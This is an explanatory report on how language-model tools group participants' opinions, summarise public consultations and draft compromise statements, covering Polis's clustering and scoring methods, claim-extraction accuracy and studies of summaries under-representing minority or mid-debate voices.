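# Language models that group opinions and draft compromises in collective decisions, and their influence on the outcome

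## What do these tools do in a group decision?

Groups making a joint decision have begun to use language models to sort their members' opinions, summarise them and draft statements that most members could accept. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can summarise, classify, translate or write text when given an instruction in ordinary language. Councils, ministries, citizens' panels and workplace teams use such tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, worked with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung on *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which covers 50 cases from 22 countries. Most government use is still ad hoc or in pilots.

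These tools are attractive because they could handle contributions from many more people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the typical size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. France's national consultation of 2019 drew 1.9 million online submissions, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of the same study. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, use the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma" to describe the difficulty: a process can hardly have equal voice, mass participation and careful discussion at once. A referendum lacks careful discussion, while a well-run assembly includes too few people for mass participation. An open online forum allows many people to talk, but an organised faction can take it over. The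 trade-off might ease if a machine could read and write cheaply on everyone's behalf.

### Forty residents and a shopping street

Suppose a town council is thinking of closing its main shopping street to cars and asks forty residents for advice. Some own shops and worry about deliveries, some cycle, one uses a wheelchair and has to park near the pharmacy, and a few have never thought about the matter. Helsinki faced a similar problem in 2023, when it used an AI image generator to work out with citizens and local businesses what to do with three central streets during a summer without cars.

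The forty residents are the participants. The council is the convener, who sets the question, invites people and receives the result. The developer is whoever built the tool or trained the model in it. All three influence the outcome. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 conversations on Polis, a platform that maps opinions from votes. Before anyone voted, the developer had limited how many groups the software could report, and the convener had chosen the opening statements.

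The decision then goes through six steps: collecting views, grouping them, summarising them, drafting proposals, choosing among the drafts, and making the decision. Real processes merge some steps, repeat others, and sometimes change the order.

### Collecting, grouping and summarising

The council first has to find out what the forty think, and the older ways of asking all have weaknesses. Public meetings favour people with free evenings and confidence. Focus groups are too small to represent a town. A poll reaches more people, but they can answer only the questions they are given, and the wording sways them. Software helps largely by making it easier for people to contribute and for organisers to follow what they say. The European Commission used machine translation to take contributions to its Conference on the Future of Europe in all 24 official EU languages, and the facilitators of a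 Belgian citizens' panel in 2023 used automatic transcription to keep track of what people said. A language model can also ask a follow-up question when a shopkeeper writes only "terrible idea".

If the residents meet and talk, they need facilitators. The usual advice, which the OECD repeats, is to split a deliberating group into tables of six to eight, so forty people need five or six tables and about as many facilitators. A good facilitator keeps time, shares out speaking turns and helps the table look for common ground without supplying the content. An AI facilitator is a model that does part of this job in a live discussion, by summarising, asking questions or prompting quiet members. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested one that also posted a devil's-advocate message when a group seemed to be agreeing too fast.

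The next step is sorting. An official with a spreadsheet can sort forty letters in an afternoon. Larger numbers call for clustering, in which an algorithm groups items so that those within a group are close together and the groups are far apart. If the residents have all voted "agree" or "disagree" on the same list of statements, the algorithm can compare their votes directly, without a language model, and put people who voted alike into an opinion group.

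Free text, such as letters to the council, needs an extra step before an algorithm can compare one text with another. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between two lists indicates how similar the texts are.

Clustering texts by their embeddings works well for sorting them by topic, but it would be a poor way to sort residents by opinion. The shopkeeper who dreads the closure and the cyclist who wants it may well write about the same things in nearly the same words. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) clustered 2,922 debate questions by their embeddings, and "Should there be a tax on junk food?" landed in the same cluster as "Should we remove all tax on food and groceries?"

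Summarising used to be the main expense. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reported that each successful Polis conversation took dozens of hours of human analysis, even though the software had already done the clustering. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) points out that earlier computational methods in general could find themes, but experts still had to interpret them and draft the report. The British government runs around 500 public consultations a year. According to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, processing the responses to a single consultation manually, often with outside consultants, can cost up to £100,000 and take several months.

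Language models have sharply cut the time it takes to sort responses by theme. Horton (2025) reported in *Government-Built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that the government's own tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. The trade magazine Public Sector Executive reported that this cost £240 and that human experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), has a waiting list and gives 2027 as the date for the full rollout across departments.

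For the shopping street, this step might produce a one-page summary: most residents would accept a closure on Saturdays, shopkeepers want lorries allowed in before ten, and several people mention disabled parking. A councillor who reads only that page won't know what it left out.

### Drafting, choosing and deciding

At the fourth step, the tool moves from reporting what people said to drafting a text that none of them wrote. A chair, a clerk or a professional mediator used to do this, working from everybody's notes. An AI mediator is a model that takes in members' views and returns group statements for them to judge. A group statement is a short text meant to express what the whole group can endorse.

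Such a text can aim for either a consensus or a compromise. A consensus is a position that all or nearly all members endorse, and forty residents might well have one on the state of the pavements. A compromise is a proposal in which each side gives something up but which each prefers to no agreement. "Close the street on Saturdays, but let delivery vans in until ten" would be a compromise if both the cyclists and the shopkeepers preferred it to no agreement.

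In one example, Bakker and colleagues asked three people whether road speed limits should be lowered. One said yes, because of pollution and deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced, and the third was mostly content with things as they were. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, and proposed stricter enforcement near places such as schools and teaching drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement reads smoothly, but it doesn't support the lower limits the first person wanted and offers driver education instead. It is up to that person to say whether this counts as common ground.

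A general chatbot with a suitable instruction can produce drafts like this. Bakker and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned from general text and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Their examples were earlier drafts that participants had rated at least six out of seven for quality. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish a tool that finds agreement among positions people have written themselves from one that generates the statement of agreement, and they think the second "risks substituting for" the group's own deliberation. This objection has some force for the forty residents, who could write their own statement if they had an evening to do it, but less for 50,000 people, who could not.

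A model can write dozens of drafts in the time a clerk needs for one, so a person or a program has to choose among them. One way is to predict each participant's opinion of each draft with a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's past ratings to score how much somebody would like a text. In Bakker and colleagues' system, the reward model takes in the question, one participant's written opinion and one draft, and returns a number for how far that participant is likely to agree. Repeating this for every participant and every draft produces a full set of predicted preferences before anyone has read the drafts.

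Predicted or real, the preferences then have to become one choice. A voting rule is a procedure that turns individual rankings or approvals into one collective choice. It sounds like a formality. Suppose that the residents rank three drafts like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Full closure | Saturdays only | No closure |
| 15 | No closure | Saturdays only | Full closure |
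| 8 | Saturdays only | No closure | Full closure |

If the group counts only first choices, full closure wins with 17 votes. In a run-off between the top two, the eight Saturday supporters move to "no closure", which wins by 23 to 17. If the drafts are compared in pairs, "Saturdays only" wins, beating full closure by 23 to 17 and no closure by 25 to 15. Three respectable rules therefore produce three different winners from the same preferences, so whoever builds one of them into the software makes a political choice, perhaps without noticing.

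The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's best-known AI mediator, is built around what Tessler and colleagues call a simulated election, which combines drafts, predicted rankings and a voting rule. Participants then see only the winning draft or a few of the leading ones. They judge these drafts, and can criticise the text and ask for a revision.

The council takes the last step. An output is advisory if those who decide may ignore it, and decisive if it takes effect without a further human choice. In the street example, the residents' statement is advisory, and the councillors still have to vote. If the council had promised in advance to enact whichever draft the software ranked first, the output would be decisive. Most problems with this step predate AI. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a public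 consultation. The OECD also finds wide agreement in the research that no digital tool can close the gap between consultation and policy.

### Steering, persuasion and changing one's mind

A tool steers a group when it shifts opinions or outcomes in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. The clearest case so far comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of three discussed how to divide real donation money among charities. With one version of the AI facilitator, participants gave a women's fund 5.5 percentage points less than participants in groups without a facilitator did. The groups did not become measurably better or worse at agreeing. Nobody had asked for less money for women. The transcripts suggest that the shift happened because the facilitator kept restating the splits that members proposed,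 including odd ones, and the repetition made the odd ones seem reasonable. The finding is exploratory, since the researchers had not designed the study around it, and only some of the nine charities' shares changed.

Persuasion requires someone who aims to change people's minds. If the council had already ordered the bollards and told the model to win residents over, that would be persuasion, and also steering if it worked. A model can also steer people without anyone intending it to. Bakker and colleagues stress that they did not train their model to hold an opinion or to win anyone over to one. That addresses intent, but not how the model's statements affect the people who read them.

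Opinions can also move for a good reason. The shopkeeper hears about the wheelchair user's trips to the pharmacy, which he had never considered, and now wants a different plan. Deliberation exists to make this possible, so such a shift is not a fault in the tool, even if the tool passed on the information. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from steering, because a tool that passes on some remarks and drops others affects which neighbours a resident hears from. A comparison with similar residents who exchange views without the tool helps. Tessler and colleagues report that AI-mediated groups ended up less divided than they began, but that result alone is equally consistent with steering and honest listening.

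### From opinion maps to live facilitators

Fixed procedures for pooling many people's judgments date back at least to the Delphi method, a twentieth-century technique for combining experts' opinions into one forecast. The present line of tools begins with Polis, which its developers started work on in 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that it grouped people only by their votes, because software of the time handled short texts too poorly to analyze what people wrote. Polis became famous through its use in Taiwan. In 2021 an automated facilitator allocated speaking time among 514 Chileans who were discussing pensions and healthcare online. Models trained to write consensus statements appeared in 2022, when Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned one. Participants preferred its statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. The Habermas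 Machine followed in 2024 and did better than human mediators in groups of up to five. By November 2025 models were fast enough to join live conversations, and Parisi and colleagues tested their facilitators with 879 people. A year later Córdova and colleagues published an experiment in which groups with an AI facilitator solved a hiring puzzle correctly more often than groups without one.

A council considering these tools for its shopping street needs to know how they work, how much they influence the people who use them, and who makes the final decision.

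## How are participants sorted into opinion groups?

Polis is probably the best-documented tool for sorting participants by opinion, and many later platforms have copied its method. Participants see one statement at a time, of at most 140 characters, and answer agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement for the others to vote on, but nobody can reply to one, so two people cannot argue back and forth. The software ignores the wording of statements, so it handled Traditional Chinese without any changes when Taiwanese activists adopted it.

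### From votes to a map

Polis keeps the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Small and colleagues explained in 2021 that an agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, which leaves much of the table empty. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement. It also drops most participants who cast fewer than seven votes, a threshold its developers call "somewhat arbitrary".

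If the council's conversation about the shopping street has 100 statements, each resident's row is a list of 100 numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with 100 dimensions. A space like that can't be drawn, so Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce it to two dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the residents' positions differ most and then, among the directions at right angles to it, the one along which they differ most. These two directions become the axes of a map. The axes have no labels, so an analyst has to work out what each one is about by looking at which statements separate people along it.

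Flattening the votes onto two axes loses much of their variation. Close to 2,000 people took part in Taiwan's 2015 conversation about whether and how Uber should operate there, and 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after moderation and the seven-vote rule. The first axis ran from Uber's supporters to its opponents and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second was related in some way to attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. The map therefore left out nearly 72% of the variation. Some of that was surely noise, but some would have been disagreement on narrower matters.

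The filled-in averages also make people who have cast few votes look like moderates, because their rows are mostly averages and so land near the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the participant voted on. A resident who voted on 25 of the 100 statements is placed twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues concede that this can place people too far out, because the software tends to show the most divisive statements early.

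Polis then groups participants using k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To save computing time, Polis first makes 100 small clusters and then combines them into two to five opinion groups. It picks the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which compares how close participants are to their own group with how far they are from the others. A new number must score best four times in a row before the display changes, so that groups don't appear and vanish as votes arrive.

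The Uber conversation produced two groups, one for the company and one against. They still agreed on a good deal, including that drivers should have liability insurance for their passengers. Agreement also depended on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi service could improve.

### Scoring agreement across groups

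Polis has a score for finding statements that all the groups like. For each group it estimates how likely a member is to agree:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results for all the groups together. Passes count among "all votes", so they lower the score. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted yet. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a documentation page from the nonprofit behind Polis, states that the purpose is to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members vote together against the statement.

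Suppose Polis has split the same forty residents into a group of thirty neighbours and a group of ten shopkeepers. All forty vote on two statements about delivery vans.

| Statement | Neighbours (30) | Shopkeepers (10) | Total who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vans must be gone by eight | 29 agree: 30/32 = 0.94 | 1 agrees: 2/12 = 0.17 | 30 | 0.16 |
| 2. Vans must be gone by ten | 20 agree: 21/32 = 0.66 | 7 agree: 8/12 = 0.67 | 27 | 0.44 |

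Statement 1 leads by 30 to 27 in a simple count. The score ranks statement 2 first because most people in each group accept it, while nearly all the shopkeepers reject statement 1.

But the result depends on how many groups the software forms. Ten of the neighbours rejected statement 2, perhaps because their children walk to school along the street before nine. If Polis reports three groups instead of two, it may well put those ten in their own group.

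| Statement | Other neighbours (20) | School-run neighbours (10) | Shopkeepers (10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vans must be gone by eight | 20 agree: 21/22 | 9 agree: 10/12 | 1 agrees: 2/12 | 0.13 |
| 2. Vans must be gone by ten | 20 agree: 21/22 | 0 agree: 1/12 | 7 agree: 8/12 | 0.05 |

Statement 1 now wins, though nobody has changed a vote. The new ranking has some basis, since each statement has a group of ten almost entirely against it, and the two-group map had hidden one of those groups inside the majority. But most of the gap between 0.13 and 0.05 comes from the one shopkeeper who agreed with statement 1, and a single vote is a weak basis for a policy. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and says on its *Opinion Group* page that there is no one "right way" to detect them.

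The score has two other weaknesses. One is that a statement can rank well without being popular in any group. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to explain "bridging" methods in general, which favour statements with support across camps. In the example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. Multiplying the shares, as Polis does, gives 0.08 for the first statement and 0.105 for the second, so the second ranks higher even though only a minority of each party approves of it.

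The other weakness is that the score can rank statements with few votes too highly. If only one neighbour and one shopkeeper have voted on a statement, and both agree, it scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, the same as statement 2 in the two-group case, which 27 people support. A statement with no votes scores 0.25, which is higher than statement 1. A convener who sorts by this score also needs to set a minimum number of votes, and should check the plain percentages before announcing that the town agrees.

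### What the developer and the convener decide

Gelauff's August 2026 study of 119 Polis conversations gives some idea of how often the number of groups is open to question. The developer's range starts at two, so the software would split even a town that agreed on nearly everything into at least two groups. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number, 85 had two groups. Gelauff recalculated the number for 112 conversations from the final votes, keeping the same range. It matched the reported number in 70 of them, rose in 33 and fell in 9. Gelauff doesn't say that the recalculated numbers are better, and the comparison doesn't show that they are. But in more than a third of these conversations, the reported number of groups depended partly on how the software arrived at it.

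Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exported votes in any meaningful way, because Polis does not recalculate the groups from scratch. Each time new votes come in, it adjusts the previous map and groups, and the data it exports contain only the last state. Random starting points made little difference. When Gelauff tried six of them on each of 180 conversations, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases. Although Polis is open-source software and many conveners publish their votes, outsiders can't check who ended up in which group. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own clustering once voting has closed.

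The developer also decides which statements people see. Polis picks the next statement at random, but with unequal chances, which depend on a priority score:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the estimated shares of people who agree with the statement and who pass on it, both calculated with the same added 1 and 2 as before. E is the statement's distance from the centre of the map, which is large for statements that separate the groups, and S is the number of votes so far. The last factor helps new statements because it starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and to 2 after fifteen.

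This formula sharply lowers a statement's priority when people disagree with it. After ten votes, a statement with which everyone agreed has 121 times the priority of one with which everyone disagreed, if their E is the same. After thirty votes the ratio is 961. This makes some sense for a tool meant to find common ground, since there is little point in asking hundreds of people about an idea that nobody likes. But the first ten voters may not be typical. If ten cyclists happen to vote first, a shopkeeper's statement could drop in priority before other shopkeepers have voted. From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug gave all statements the same priority, and Gelauff suggests using that period as a natural experiment to study the formula's effects.

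Conveners also have influence, first through the seed statements they write before anyone votes. The median conversation opened with 23 of them, and by the end they made up 17.6% of all its statements. Participants disagreed with seed statements more often, in 29.4% of votes compared with 17.0% for statements from participants. This may be because conveners set out to provoke or because participants write things they expect others to like, but the data don't show which.

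About half of the conveners used strict moderation, under which no new statement appears until the convener approves it. Across all the conversations for which Gelauff gives figures, conveners rejected around 45% of submitted statements, though a few huge conversations dominate that figure and the typical rate was lower. Participants are not told when their statements are rejected. Rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes had drawn noticeably more passes than comparable statements but not significantly more disagreement, which is consistent with conveners removing confusing or off-topic statements. No such check is possible for statements rejected before anyone voted, and a convener could also reject statements because they express unwelcome opinions.

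Even without moderation, participants see only some of the statements. In conversations that kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of those available, compared with 93% where the list stayed short. People spent the same time either way, a median of 226 seconds in their first session, and cast 27 votes in the long conversations and 33 in the short ones. Most of a typical participant's row in a long conversation therefore consists of averages of other people's votes. A council with forty residents would benefit from keeping the list short, especially since Small and colleagues put the method's lower limit at dozens of people and tens of statements.

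### Objections to the method, and alternatives

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) objects to filling in missing answers because it credits people with attitudes they never expressed. If a resident skips the question about parking, Polis gives them the average opinion on parking, which may be nothing like their own. Grossi also objects that PCA is not designed for yes-or-no data. PCA keeps the total squared distance between the original positions and the flat map as small as possible, and Grossi asks whether this is the right aim in a democracy.

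K-means has a similar problem. It minimises the total squared distance between people and their group's centre, which can be small even when a few people are far from any centre. The wheelchair user from the shopping street might side with the shopkeepers on vehicle access and with the cyclists on traffic. K-means would still put this person in one of the two groups, and the report would present that group's typical votes as that person's own. Grossi argues from how the algorithms work and does not measure how many people this misplaces in real conversations.

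Other methods avoid some of these problems. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) groups yes-or-no ballots by Hamming distance, the number of items on which two ballots differ, and uses a real ballot as the centre of each group. A council could then publish one resident's actual votes as typical of a group, whereas k-means produces an average that may match nobody's votes. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) describes a method for answers that fall into categories. On congressional votes about 16 issues, it found subgroups within the parties, and the two main Republican ones differed mostly over missile and anti-satellite programmes. This result may not carry over to Polis, because participants there skip many statements, while members of Congress vote on most of what comes before them.

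The best grouping also depends on what the convener wants it for. The organisers of Kultur Komitee, a Swiss citizens' panel on cultural projects, needed six discussion groups of six or seven people with similar preferences. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), k-means often produces uneven groups or excludes outliers. The study's alternative was to cut the PCA map into slices like a pizza, with the same number of people in each. This method is easy to understand and works for forming discussion groups, but it would describe public opinion poorly because a cut can split a cluster of people who agree.

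For the fairness problem, Grossi points to research on fair clustering, including work by Bera and colleagues (2019) and by Kellerhals and Peters (2024). This research defines "fair" in several ways. Some algorithms limit how over- or under-represented any demographic group can be in a cluster. That would be an odd rule for opinion groups, because if older residents do want to keep the parking spaces, spreading them evenly across the groups would hide the fact. Proportional fairness looks more useful. Forty residents and four centres make one centre for every ten people, so any ten residents have a justified complaint if some other spot on the map is closer to each of them than their nearest centre. The ten school-run neighbours could make that complaint if there were four groups, but not if there were three. Voting theory has related guarantees for the choice of statements. In Grossi's view,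 researchers have yet to define precisely the problem of making the flattening step fair too.

A convener can also sort participants without an algorithm. The Computational Democracy Project notes that people's answers to a few hand-picked statements could define the groups. For example, the council might compare residents who agreed with "I run a business on this street" with everyone else. Every resident could check how the groups were divided and argue about it, though the council would choose which statements to use.

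### Sorting free text

Letters, interviews and open survey answers come without votes, so software usually groups the claims they contain. A language model extracts short claims from each text, such as "vans should be gone by ten". Another model turns each claim into an embedding, an algorithm clusters the embeddings, and a language model names each cluster based on some of its claims. *Talk to the City*, a free tool from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, uses a similar method. It extracts the key arguments from responses and groups similar ones into clusters and subclusters, which readers can explore on a map.

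These clusters group claims, not people, so grouping the participants takes another step. In Generative Social Choice, a method that Revel and Pénigaud describe, a model condenses the texts into fifty items, predicts whether each participant would agree with each item, and groups the participants by these predictions. Grossi's complaint about filled-in votes applies more strongly here, since all the responses used for grouping are predicted.

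The most useful test of the extraction step is in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (Chausson and Ross, 2026). Chausson and Ross grouped tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup by topic and by the community of users who posted them. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 batches of 30 tweets and asked for the main claims. For 24 of the batches, one of the researchers also wrote down the claims by hand. The model found 56% of the hand-written claims in the election tweets and 63% in the World Cup tweets, counting partial matches. Exact matches alone came to 29% and 23%.

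The claims the model did report were mostly right. The researchers judged that 88% and 87% of its pairings of a claim with a tweet were correct. In most of the errors, the claim went further than the tweet, as when a tweet that blamed FIFA, football's governing body, for "enabling situations like this" became "FIFA is corrupt". Sometimes the model took sarcasm literally. Every claim it reported appeared in at least one tweet in the batch. Letters to a council might be easier for a model than tweets, which are short, sarcastic and full of allusions, but letters are also longer, so a model could miss more.

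Embedding can put opposite claims close together, just as it does with whole texts, and clustering then adds more errors. Chausson and Ross extracted 15,871 claims about the election, which their algorithm merged into 9,332 clusters. They set aside clusters with fewer than five tweets, which left 1,022. They then moved misplaced claims and merged duplicates by hand, which reduced the total to 594. A minimum of five is reasonable for studying which claims recur on social media, but in a consultation of forty people it would remove a concern raised by only one person, such as disabled parking. Some algorithms drop rare claims without anyone setting such a minimum. HDBSCAN, which a page of notes on *Talk to the City* lists among the tool's methods, groups points that lie close together and can leave scattered ones out.

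Group names can also be inaccurate. One way to check them is to test whether a model can use them to sort new texts correctly. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports such a test in an appendix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64 clusters of text, and a model then sorted new texts into them using only the names and descriptions. It chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing, so the names were informative but often led to the wrong cluster. The texts were not opinions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well behind today's models.

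Newer models still have this difficulty, because a text can fit several themes. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Each model correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, on average. But when the models could make up their own themes, all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of comments, and they split three or four ways on 78%. Giving them a list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts raised full agreement to 29.9%.

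Much of this disagreement arises because a comment can fairly be given more than one label. A convenience-store worker wrote that the rule would force shops to stock perishable food that would spoil. One model labelled the comment "small store burden", another "inventory waste", and the other two labelled it as small-business impact. But an official who sees forty comments about waste gets a different impression from one who sees forty about small businesses, and which of these the official sees depends on the choice of model. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the comments they disagree on to a human reader. With open-ended themes, the reader would get nearly every comment, so this is practical only with a fixed list of themes, which can miss concerns nobody expected.

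*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the themes open-ended while making them easy to check. Its system sorted 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on online consumer protection and attached a word-for-word quotation to every topic it assigned, producing 20,951 quotations. It picked up concerns outside the predefined categories, including age verification and censorship by payment companies. With the quotation next to the label, an official can see when the model has turned a complaint about FIFA into an accusation of corruption. Quotations don't reveal claims that a model failed to extract, which made up 44% of the election claims and 37% of the World Cup claims in Chausson and Ross's test.

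## Do model-written summaries leave people out?

Decision-makers often read a summary instead of what participants wrote. In the United States, an agency must justify a final regulation on the record formed by public comments on the proposal and the agency's replies. Najera and colleagues cite research showing that agencies routinely adjust rules in response to comments. If an official reads only a model's summary of the comments, an argument the summary omits has little chance of changing the rule, even if the tool is purely advisory.

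Suppose the council gets a one-page summary of what the forty residents wrote about the shopping street. The page might omit disabled parking, which only the wheelchair user raised. It might give a point the wrong weight, attributing three complaints about noise to "many residents". It might distort an opinion, saying that a shopkeeper supports full closure when they would accept a Saturday closure if vans could come before ten. Or it might invent something, such as demand for a cycle lane that nobody mentioned. Invention is the easiest of these errors to catch, because a suspicious councillor can look for the source and find none, whereas noticing an omission requires knowing what the residents wrote.

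### How well do summaries cover minority opinions?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a data set for testing how well summaries cover individual opinions. The researchers asked ten questions, each to a separate group of 300 people in the United States, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The others were open-ended, such as how people would change the tipping system.

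Five models then wrote 750 summaries, and 4,500 other people judged them. Each judge wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well a summary reflected it. The researchers call this rating representativeness. The judges also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and said whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Their own opinions had not gone into the summary, so a low representativeness rating could also mean that none of the original participants shared the judge's opinion.

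Collecting human ratings for every pairing of an opinion with a summary would take too long. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on 80% of the human judgements to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, much as a reward model does. They used it to compare 18 models, all available by 2025, on sets of 10 to 300 opinions. Averaged over all four ratings, the best model scored 0.62 and the worst 0.55. Scores rose until a model had about 100 opinions to summarise and then levelled off.

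To test whether the summaries represented minorities less well, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who answered yes as the minority, and every model represented this group less well than it represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on a two-sided question about the Trump administration's tariffs and was about 0.02 on an open question about how AI had changed people's lives. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, a gap of 0.08 is roughly two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale.

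Another test covered all ten questions. An algorithm classed opinions as minority views if their text embeddings lay far from the rest. These opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, whereas opinions picked at random scored 0.001 lower.

These two definitions of a minority can include different people. Someone may feel outnumbered while holding a common opinion. The embedding test could miss someone who opposes the majority in words similar to theirs. It is probably better at finding people who raise an unusual subject, like the resident who needs to park near the pharmacy.

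The gaps are small, but they are averages. A gap of 0.04 could mean that all minority opinions are represented slightly less clearly, or that most are represented well and a few are left out. The instructions may have contributed to the gaps, since they asked for an overall summary and did not mention minority views. The choice of model seems to matter less. In the embedding test, the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from a tiny open one to GPT-5, so a newer model won't necessarily close it.

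### Can another model check the summary?

A council could ask a second model whether the summary covers each resident's letter. DeliberationBank tested this by giving general-purpose models the same task as its human judges. It measured agreement between the models and the judges by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. No model got above 0.4 on any rating, though with five worked examples GPT-5 reached 0.42 for representativeness but only 0.12 for informativeness.

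The researchers' own trained judge did better, at 0.50 for representativeness, on questions it had trained on. A question about a shopping street would be new to it, like the two new questions the researchers tested, about phones in schools and flexible working. On those two, the judge's rank correlation with people, a closely related measure, fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

Some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, and such ratings are noisy, which limits how closely any model can match them. Still, a council can't rely on a check this weak to find out whether a summary omits a particular letter. The check is more useful for averages over thousands of opinions, such as the minority gaps, because random errors cancel out. But systematic errors would remain if the trained judge recognises unusual opinions less well than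 common ones. It would then score unusual opinions lower even when the summary covers them, and the true gap would be smaller than the reported one.

### Who drops out of a summary of a debate?

Older automatic measures compare a summary with the source as a whole, so they are poor at detecting when a summary mixes up who held which position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates this with a toy debate about spending more on doughnuts. On one common measure, an accurate summary in different words scored 0.62, while a summary that swapped the supporter's and the opponent's views scored 0.72.

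They therefore check one speaker at a time. A model given only the summary extracts everything about a given speaker, and a program compares the result with the original speech. If the summary left the speaker out, the score is zero. Three human experts checked a sample of these extractions and found 96% of them accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. When a model summarised a whole debate at once, the summary generally represented speakers in the middle of the debate poorly. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small open models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the pattern.

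Hierarchical summarising worked better. A model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then summarises each heading across all the speeches, and finally merges these summaries into one text. With this method, scores depended less on when someone spoke for all five models, while a shorter version without the middle step was less reliable. Scores became more even partly because some speakers' scores fell. For Claude Sonnet 4, the regression results imply that the score of a speaker halfway through a debate rose from about 0.17 to 0.26, while that of the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

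The DeliberationBank researchers list order bias as a problem in their introduction, but they didn't find a similar order effect in their own test. When two models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's position made no consistent difference to its score. The results may differ because the studies measure inclusion differently. A member of parliament scores zero if the summary contains nothing under their name, whereas a comment on tariffs can score well because somebody else made the same point. If so, order matters most for points that only one person makes.

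In the parliamentary debates, coverage also varied by party. The Claude models' summaries covered more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, and so did Phi-4's when it summarised hierarchically, which made it leave out fewer people. The gap was mainly in how much of a speech the summaries included, and much less in whether they reported it accurately. The comparison adjusts for speaking order but not for the length or content of speeches, so differences in how the parties' members speak could explain part of the gap.

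Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that these translations had already lost some of the meaning, because the Parliament often translates through a third language. Hierarchical summarising did not remove the party gap or the language gap.

### How do government tools compare with human analysts?

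Consultation tools usually produce a list of themes with counts, which officials use to write their report. A concern can get lost when the tool draws up the list or when it assigns themes to the responses. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), from Britain's Department for Transport, tests both steps by having some analysts work without seeing the tool's output and others start from it and change what they disagree with.

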